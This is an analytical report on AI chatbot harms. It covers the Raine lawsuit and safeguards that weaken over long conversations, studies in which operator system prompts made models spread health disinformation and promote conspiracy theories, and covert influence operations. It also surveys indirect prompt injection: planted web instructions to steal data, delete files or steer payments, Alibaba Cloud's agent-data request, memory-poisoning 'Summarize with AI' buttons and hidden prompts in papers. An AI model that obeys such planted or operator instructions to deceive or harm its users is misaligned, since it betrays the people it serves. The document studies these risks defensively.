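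According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, which relies on an NBC News report of the filing, OpenAI says Adam Raine broke its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds OpenAI's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

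The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The more than 100 referrals support both sides' arguments. They are evidence that the safeguards often worked and that ChatGPT did not go along with everything he wrote. They also suggest that the system repeatedly responded to signs of danger, but nothing stopped the conversations.

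OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive material. In December the company added that the family wanted only a select portion to stay sealed. The full transcripts matter most because they could show whether ChatGPT gave the answers the family complains of only after Adam Raine had disguised his purpose. The family alleges that in the final conversation ChatGPT acknowledged what he meant and continued anyway, which, if accurate, means that disguise cannot explain that answer.

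### The case in court

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped Raine with eleven similar lawsuits against OpenAI so that one court in San Francisco could manage them together (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported this, while Matthew Raine and one other plaintiff opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a judge took charge of the group.

In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The lawsuit was already a year old but still at an early stage. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no trial date and no ruling on whether OpenAI was responsible for Adam Raine's death.

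*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more suits filed on 13 and 14 October alone, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June.

### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which explains how its safeguards were meant to work. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with sympathy. The models were also supposed to direct people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Separate classifiers were supposed to block any answer that broke these rules.

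OpenAI then acknowledged that the safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

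A safeguard that weakens as a conversation gets longer can fail even when the user isn't trying to bypass it. People who confide in a chatbot keep talking to it, and that is enough to weaken the safeguard.

The Raines' lawyers treat the post as an admission that OpenAI knew of the flaw and hid it. OpenAI wrote only that it had learned of the flaw "over time", so the post does not show whether the company knew before Adam's death in April.

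The lawyers also cite test results from the document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. By their reading, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when testers sent a single request, but 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, the perfect score on single requests was a poor guide to how GPT-4o would behave in longer conversations.

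Repetition would be a problem even if safety training did not degrade, because the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts applies equally to someone who is not attacking anything. Suppose that a safeguard fails on one sensitive message in a thousand and that the failures are independent. A person who sends 300 such messages then has a

1 − 0.999^300 = 26 percent

chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Real failures are probably not independent, because an unsafe answer stays in the conversation and can influence the next one.

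Moderation software that judges each message separately can also miss a risk that is obvious from the whole conversation. The family alleges that OpenAI's software rated the self-harm risk of the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0 percent, despite months of earlier messages about suicide.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has since changed its models and product. In August 2025, it said that GPT-5 gave at least 25 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The next month, it introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when a teenager may be in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. It had also begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

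Only some of those changes addressed conversation length. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May 2026 OpenAI reported on safety summaries, which carry signs of risk forward for the model to consider later. It said the summaries improved "safe-response performance" by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries, so the summaries seem not to have made those answers much worse.

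All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests and are relative, so they do not show how often ChatGPT still fails. A cut of 65 to 80 percent leaves 20 to 35 percent of the original failures. If the 39 percent is a relative rise in the share of safe responses, that share was at most 72 percent before the change (1 ÷ 1.39 = 0.72). The test cases were probably difficult, so ordinary conversations should go better. But ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so even a very low failure rate could affect many people.

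Some of the changes involve another person instead of relying on the model's answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to name a friend, relative or carer whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. This could help even after the model has given a bad answer, but only if the user has already named someone and OpenAI notices the danger. It also means that staff may read some very private conversations.

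### Whether he hacked the safeguard or it failed

OpenAI's argument has some merit. A chatbot cannot check what people tell it, and many people have good reasons to discuss suicide. If it refused every such conversation, it would turn away people who need to talk. Someone who hides their purpose makes it much harder for the chatbot to respond safely, and a company can't reasonably promise that nobody will ever mislead its chatbot.

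But the safeguards in the Raine case were there to protect the user himself, whereas most of the content filters in earlier cases protected other people from the user. Microsoft's image filters, for example, protected celebrities from Storm-2139's customers, who could fairly be blamed for bypassing them. A person in distress may hide it from a chatbot, just as they might from a parent or a doctor, so safeguards that work only for people who are open about their intentions will miss many of those who need them. "Failed" therefore seems a better word than "hacked", even if OpenAI is right that Raine disguised his purpose.

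The terms of use are an even weaker defence. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is unlikely to stop anyone in a crisis. If breaking that rule were enough to clear OpenAI, almost nobody harmed in this way could hold the company responsible. The parental permission rule is a stronger defence, because a parent who knew about the account might have supervised it. However, OpenAI gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, according to Bernard and Hendrix, so it plainly expected teenagers to use it.

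OpenAI's filing also lists "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes. This matters because the Raines are suing under strict product liability, which can make a maker liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The maker generally has a defence if the harm came from a misuse that nobody could have expected. That defence looks difficult here because OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to deal with people who wanted to hurt themselves, and it had banned bypassing safeguards in the expectation that some users would try. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that it did not foresee how far the safeguards would weaken over months of use, so the date when it learned of the weakness is very important.

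Edelson's reply that ChatGPT did exactly what OpenAI had programmed it to do also goes too far. By the family's own account, the May 2024 rules that required ChatGPT to stay in the conversation also barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The answers the family describes would have broken that second rule. The family's better argument is that the product was defective, even if OpenAI did not intend the result, because the two instructions conflicted and OpenAI should have known which one ChatGPT would fail to follow.

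OpenAI had already used a similar defence against The New York Times. The Munich court's reasoning about simple prompts, in GEMA's case over song lyrics, would favour the Raines if the transcripts show that bypassing the safeguards took little effort. But German copyright law does not bind a Californian court, and unlike GEMA, the Raines have to prove that the product's defects contributed to a death. Evidence that the safeguards were weak would not prove that by itself.

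The state attorneys general may have an easier task. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not, and they cite easily bypassed guardrails as part of the evidence. Under that theory, a user's success in easily bypassing a safeguard supports the case against the company, regardless of the user's intent or any rules the user broke.

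## Health disinformation and conspiracy theories produced on request

Adam Raine wrote his own prompts to ChatGPT, but a chatbot can also harm its users through hidden instructions written by someone else. Anyone who rents a model from its maker, known as an operator, can write its system prompt. A dishonest operator can use that prompt to make the model produce disinformation, meaning false claims spread on purpose. The operator is then the attacker, and the model acts against the intentions of both its maker and its users.

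Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, tested five models this way, instructing each to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, authoritative and scientific tone. The models also had to invent references from highly reputable sources, according to UniSA (2025), the university where Modi works. The researchers then asked each model ten questions, twice. The questions included whether sunscreen causes skin cancer and whether 5G causes infertility, according to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025).

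Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 of their answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. The false answers included claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics.

The 88 percent is an average over five models, and a different selection would have changed it. Claude's 40 percent is also rough, because it comes from only ten different questions. The study measured what the models would write, and no patient read the answers or acted on them.

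The researchers also looked at the GPT Store, OpenAI's public catalogue of customised chatbots. They were able to set up a similar chatbot there, and they searched for existing ones that seemed to give disinformation. Respiratory Therapy's *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation* puts the rate of disinformation from publicly available chatbots in the store at 97 percent. The researchers had searched for bad examples, so this rate does not apply to the store as a whole. But the public could have used those chatbots, which makes them more worrying than the five in the laboratory.

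Chatbots also get health questions wrong without being instructed to. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five popular chatbots in February 2025, on topics already prone to misinformation. "Problematic" is a looser standard than "disinformation", so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a malicious operator of such a chatbot would be making an already unreliable source worse.

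### Newer chatbots

All five models now have successors. In November 2025, many of the same researchers sent each of six consumer chatbots 90 requests for false health claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. Thirty of the requests were direct, 30 used a character as a disguise and 30 used fiction. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of each 30 produced disinformation.

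| Chatbot (model) | Direct | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini appeared as safe as ChatGPT and Claude when requests were direct, but nearly all the disinformation it produced was in response to disguised requests. Copilot, Grok and Meta AI complied with about half or more of the direct requests, so many users would not have needed a jailbreak. Grok was less likely to comply when the request used a character than when it was direct.

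Newer products were not always safer. Copilot rejected every direct request in a similar test in 2023 but granted almost half in 2025, while ChatGPT improved over the same period. Both products ran on recent OpenAI models, so the difference may have come from the filters around the model, although the versions were not identical. A perfect score also doesn't prove that a chatbot will always refuse, because one that fails 3 percent of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of refusing all 90 requests, if the requests were independent.

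These results do not show whether the weakness found in the first study still exists, because the researchers typed their requests as ordinary users, without writing the system prompts. People can also try another chatbot if ChatGPT refuses. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios*, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced nearly all the medical disinformation that testers requested. GPT-4o, used through Copilot, produced it in 35 of 50 cases.

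### What a jailbreak adds to persuasion

A false answer does harm only if someone believes it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief directly in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part. They then discussed the theory with a model secretly instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their confidence again afterwards. The median conversation took between five and six minutes in the first three experiments and almost ten in the fourth.

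The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been almost entirely removed through further training by the research group FAR.AI. This is not prompt hacking, but it shows roughly what a perfect jailbreak would make possible. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The second experiment used standard GPT-4o, which argued for the theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

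Removing the safeguards therefore added about 1.7 points to the model's power to mislead, with a 95 percent interval from −0.4 to 3.9, so the true effect could be zero. The two groups of participants joined separately, which makes the comparison weaker than one within a single experiment, but a large effect seems very unlikely. Jailbreaking GPT-4o for this purpose would have been nearly pointless, because its filters did not stop an operator who simply asked.

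The other two experiments show that this depends on the model and its instructions. In the third, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they tested four newer models with their normal safeguards, using the original instructions, which allowed invented evidence. The table shows what happened when each model was told to argue for a conspiracy theory.

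| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

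GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it had been told to promote, and its users ended up believing the theory less. A jailbreak could therefore change its behavior a lot, but would be much less useful to a propagandist, who could get what they wanted from the other three models without one.

Claude's result is surprising because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 90 requests in the health tests. The model and subject were different, which may explain the discrepancy. Another possible explanation is that the health requests came from a user, while the conspiracy instructions came from an operator, whose system prompt is supposed to carry more authority. If so, tests of public chatbots will make models look safer than they are when a dishonest operator deploys them.

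The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o ended up arguing against the theory, but the effect also shrank when it argued for the theory. Debunking remained about as effective as before. Operators could add such an instruction with almost no effort or downside, but those who want to deceive people would leave it out. Protecting people from such operators requires the model's maker to build in something similar, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.2.

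Even a model that tells the truth can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude but does not seem to have been more persuasive. A filter that checks whether each statement is true would miss much of this misleading persuasion.

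### Whether people can recover

Participants whose model had argued for a conspiracy theory then learned that it might have misled them. A second model, which had the full transcript, rebutted its false claims in another conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than at the start. One participant in the second experiment was 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99 percent after they talked to GPT-4o and fell to 10 percent after the correction.

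This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and addressed the very claims people had just read. Someone misled by a website's chatbot is unlikely to get anything comparable. The researchers were right to correct everyone before they left, but as a result the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. A correction also cannot undo what someone did in the meantime, such as relying on a diet instead of cancer treatment for a year.

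Other results also suggested limits on how well the models could promote false beliefs. When the unguarded GPT-4o argued against a theory, 16 percent of participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after debunking. After promotion, it rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither rise was statistically significant, so people seem to be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe.

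The participants were all undecided, which probably made them easier to persuade than firm believers or sceptics. They had also agreed to talk to a chatbot for a study, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience first.

### How far propaganda spreads

Influence operations are covert attempts to sway public debate. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed rating them by how far they spread, because outsiders can rarely measure changes in belief while an operation is running. A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and its movement between communities leaves traces that anyone can check.

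OpenAI uses the scale in its reports on misuse of ChatGPT, which Nimmo now helps write. The table lists the scale's six categories, with operations OpenAI rated in 2025 and 2026.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" (China) |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | "High Five" (Philippines), "Stop News" (Russia) |
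| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food" and the "International Burke Institute" (both Russia) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "Trolling Stone" (several countries), "No Bell" (Russia) |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | "Dark Clark" (Russia) |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of these |

Most of the operators did not need to trick ChatGPT. They hid their location, because OpenAI does not offer its service in Russia or China, and then asked for comments, articles or translations. A request for a short complaint about electricity prices looks the same whether it comes from a householder or a propagandist. These cases therefore mostly involve deception about who is asking, and are only borderline examples of prompt hacking.

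The operations with the least impact often drew little engagement beyond their own comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Chinese operation that posted a video smearing a Pakistani activist and generated 220 comments for it. The video showed 199 comments, so most of the visible reaction was probably fake. Another operation, High Five, run by a marketing company in the Philippines, wrote several hundred comments for one news post, which had about 23,000 in total. None of the High Five comments that OpenAI found received more than single-digit numbers of replies, likes or shares.

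The influence operation Tech and Tariffs used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports little or no engagement with most of its posts. Related accounts spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data, so OpenAI was investigating people who had attacked it. This makes its low assessment of the operation's impact more credible, because a high one would have made its opponents look more dangerous.

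The best evidence that an audience matters more than wording comes from the Fish Food case. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators traced six tweets that ChatGPT had written in answer to a single prompt. The least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers, while the most popular got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers. Differences in the tweets' wording are very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

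The same report shows that a refusal may not stop a campaign. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views. By the user's account, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3 percent, had received over 300 shares or comments. The user had no obvious reason to understate the response.

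### What the ratings leave out

A high category does not always mean a large effect. In May 2016 a Russian propaganda organisation, the Internet Research Agency, arranged two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns. Nimmo puts this in Category 6 because it risked violence. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and no one was injured.

An operation can also do serious harm without spreading. The Chinese user's reports described false complaints meant to get dissidents' accounts restricted, and a fake obituary for one dissident. According to them, some targets had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but the purpose was to silence particular people, which does not require a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly criticizes the scale for working better on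 operations meant to go viral than on others.

The ratings are also judgements that can change. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3 because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI lowered it to Category 2 in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, after other researchers showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their material without the website owners' knowledge.

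The published cases are also a partial sample, because OpenAI cannot monitor open models. The Chinese user's reports mentioned experiments with such models. The most careful operators may also be missing.

### Whether cheap falsehood changes the problem

Ashley Hopkins, the senior author of the 2025 health study, said that malicious actors will "inevitably attempt to exploit" a technology that is open to misuse, according to Cyprus Mail. Models can write convincing falsehoods in any quantity, and the conspiracy experiments show that a few minutes of conversation can change what people think. On this view, the problem is much larger than when propagandists had to write everything themselves, because persuasion now takes so little effort.

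The opposing view is that propagandists have always had enough text but lack an audience that trusts them. Fish Food's operator asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for campaigns in Africa, one of which would have cost up to $600,000 a year. The plans included local agents and large public events, which a chatbot cannot supply. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that using ChatGPT for research had made another operation's work more convenient but had not necessarily made the operation more capable.

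The ratings have risen, which might seem to support Hopkins. The Decoder reported that no operation in OpenAI's first such study, in 2024, was rated above Category 2. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI rated Dark Clark at Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level.

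But Dark Clark owed much of its credibility to human staff. It ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and hired local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of the centre's published material seemed to be the employees' own research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to forge leaked documents. AI therefore wrote relatively little of what the public saw from Dark Clark, the operation that spread furthest.

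A second Russian front, the International Burke Institute, worked in a similar way with less success. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT wrote the posts that advertised them. Copying scholarship made the institute look respectable and took even less effort than generating text.

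AI-written text mattered more in the operations that placed articles in the press. No Bell's operator used ChatGPT to write long commentaries, and African news sites published many articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not seem to exist. The operation's Facebook pages had almost no influence by comparison. The Iranian operation in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* placed almost 100 articles under fake names, by Bot Mutiny's count. Editors are more likely to accept a fluent article than a clumsy one, so good text helped the operators reach newspaper readers. They could have hired writers instead, but a model is faster and cheaper.

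For posts and comments, then, the evidence favours the view that reach and trust limit the effect of disinformation. It is much less reassuring about chatbots. People in the conspiracy experiments discussed their own doubts with a chatbot rather than scrolling past a stranger's tweet, and those who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction. Popular chatbots also already have the audience that a propagandist's new account would have to build. Modi and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly one in six adults said they used chatbots for health information.

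A dishonest operator would still have to attract users to their own chatbot, and neither the health studies nor OpenAI's reports identify an operator who did so on a large scale. The danger would be greater if someone could influence a chatbot that people already trust, for instance by publishing falsehoods in sources it uses.

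## Text planted for AI systems to read and repeat

Popular chatbots search the web before they answer many questions, so anyone who can publish a page may be able to influence their answers to other people. One way is to plant an instruction for the AI, such as an order to recommend a certain company. This is indirect prompt injection, the method used in EchoLeak. Another way is to publish a false claim and wait for an AI to repeat it. That is not prompt hacking, because a chatbot that reports the contents of a web page is working as designed. Either method can mislead the person who reads the answer.

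### Google's scan of the web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds copies of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software picked out pages with phrases typical of such attacks. Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. These checks were needed because most matches came from harmless material, such as articles and research papers about prompt injection.

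Most of the real instructions fell into six categories:

- Pranks. One told AI assistants to tweet like a bird, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*.
- Helpful guidance. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, such as a reminder to check the facts.
- Search promotion. Businesses told assistants to describe them as the best in their field. One long example seemed to come from automated marketing software.
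- Deterrence. Many pages told AI systems to stay away, and one tried to lure them to another page that never finishes loading.
- Data theft. Some pages told an AI to collect information such as passwords and email it to the attacker.
- Destruction. A few pages told an AI to delete all the files on its user's computer.

Google classed attempts to steal or destroy data as malicious, but those it found were crude. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and it thought the file-deleting instruction it examined was unlikely to work.

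Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. The percentage is hard to interpret because Google gives no totals. The rise could be from 25 cases to 33, which might mean very little, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be more worrying. Common Crawl's snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not mention correcting for that.

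The scan left out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying. Google plans to study social media separately. Common Crawl also contains no private emails or shared documents, which an attacker can use to target a particular victim.

### How common planted instructions are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the totals that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for nearly 4,000 known phrases, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two services that scan the internet for connected computers brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table shows what the instructions were for. Some had more than one purpose.

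| Purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain private data | 13 | 10 |

Attempts to steal data are rare. Of the 13 found, nine were requests for a system prompt, which is often harmless to reveal, and four were requests for other secrets. Site operators wrote about 81 percent of the instructions in the Common Crawl data, and they seem to object mainly to AI programs that copy their pages. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an instruction at that time.

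Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models the pages containing 100 of the planted prompts, in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 8 percent for small models reading plain text and 0.6 percent for commercial models such as GPT. In six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it.

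A skilled attacker might succeed more often than these low rates suggest. Many of the planted prompts were simple orders, such as to print random numbers, whereas EchoLeak used a prompt written to get past a particular product's defences. Some of the models' apparent resistance was also due to errors. A page's full code was too long for some models, and between a fifth and a quarter of the trials that used full code ended in an error.

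The search could also miss instructions that were not in English or used unfamiliar wording. A malicious site can show its instructions only to AI visitors and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page. The figure of one page in 124,000 is therefore a minimum.

### Tools for sale

In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed forums were advertising tools for planting instructions, with prices starting at about $150 a month. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, the tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing text meant for an AI. Calendar invitations work well for this because some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant may read one that its user never accepted.

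Proofpoint called the methods experimental and said it was debatable whether an AI would obey the instruction in one of the PDF files. It suspects that most criminals have had little reason to switch to these methods because tricking people still works well. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, notes that Proofpoint had not established that these attacks were widespread. The advertisements are evidence that sellers expect customers, but not that any customer has stolen anything.

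Some planted instructions are attempts at fraud. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at AI agents that can spend money. Instructions on another page were meant to steer payments to a donation link. Forcepoint saw the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. That inference seems weak, because people evidently copy pranks and copyright notices too. In the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, 54 templates account for 95 percent of the total.

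Proofpoint also mentions a scam page that Unit 42 discovered. The page contained instructions meant to get AI systems that check advertisements to approve it. If that worked, the victims would be people who trusted the advertisement, even if they had never used AI.

### Alibaba Cloud's requests for data

The most detailed request for private information came from a large Chinese company, Alibaba Cloud. On 2 December 2026 it acknowledged that its official command-line tool, which developers use to control its services by typing commands, had returned instructions to AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the case came to light when a developer's requests began to fail after about an hour of normal use. Some brought back a long block of English text instead of an answer.

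The text contained a request for the agent to provide the computer's login name and internet address, the email address attached to the developer's code, and the location of the project's code. The request also covered the agent's name, model, task, operating instructions and available tools. The developer's requests to the service did not require any of this information.

Alibaba Cloud said that frequent requests from a user's agent had triggered a policy against automated abuse. Under that policy, it blocked the requests and asked for details of the agent's environment to help tell suspicious traffic from ordinary use. The company said it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such measures in future only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

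This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The developer later got the same text from a single request, which only needed to carry the official tool's identifier. However, his earlier hour of use may have affected that result, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. Requesting the user's email address also seems excessive for the stated purpose. Most of the prompts that Khodayari and colleagues found for detecting AI visitors call only for a particular word or phrase in the reply, which can be enough to expose an AI.

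There is no evidence that any agent sent the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. The developer sent nothing and noticed the problem because his requests had stopped working. If an agent had sent the data without telling its user and then received a normal answer, the user might never have known.

A scan of the web could not have found this prompt, because the service sent it straight to a program and it never appeared on a page. Avoiding unfamiliar websites would not have helped either, since the prompt came from a supplier the developer had chosen, over a connection with a valid security certificate.

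### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Companies also plant instructions to win customers. Many assistants now remember facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites that exploit this memory with a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

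In February 2026 Microsoft reported finding 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, though it had looked for only 60 days and only at links in email traffic. Every case involved a real business, in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security company. Anyone can add such a button to a website with free software.

Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would not stop this method, because the request reaches the model as the user's own message and the model has no obvious way to tell that it came from a link. The user could read the request before or after clicking, but someone who wants a quick summary probably won't.

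Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented story about a finance chief who clicks a button on a blog and, weeks later, signs a contract worth millions on an assistant's advice. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the real buttons or show that anyone got different advice as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. So there is good evidence that companies are trying to plant recommendations, but little about how often they succeed.

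Businesses have long tried to rank higher in search results, so the method adds little to what they could already attempt. Unlike with ordinary advertising, though, the customer hears the praise from their own assistant. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a whole website may trust comments that strangers leave there.

### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Some researchers have also hidden prompts in their papers to get positive reviews. Other researchers review a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and some now use AI to help. Crouse (2025), in *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments*, writes that the newspaper Nikkei found hidden prompts in 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on arXiv, a website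 where researchers share their work, often before review.

The authors had made the instructions white or microscopic so that people would not see them. Ten of the papers contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend accepting the paper, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

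Eighteen is a minimum, because Lin searched for known phrases and would have missed others. Authors could also put an instruction in the copy they send for review and leave it out of the public version. Lin found no examples in published, peer-reviewed papers, but authors could have removed the text before publication.

One defence was that the text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this because every instruction would have helped the author. An author setting a real trap could have asked for something neutral or obviously wrong, such as a review of a different paper.

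To catch reviewers who broke its policy on AI use, the organisers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers that would subtly influence any review an AI helped to write, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). They removed the reviews that broke the policy, without judging their quality. ICML also rejected just under 500 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, over violations of the policy, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One critic called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers. ICML's rules forbid authors from using prompt injection, but ICML does not penalise hidden text that only tries to detect AI reviewers.

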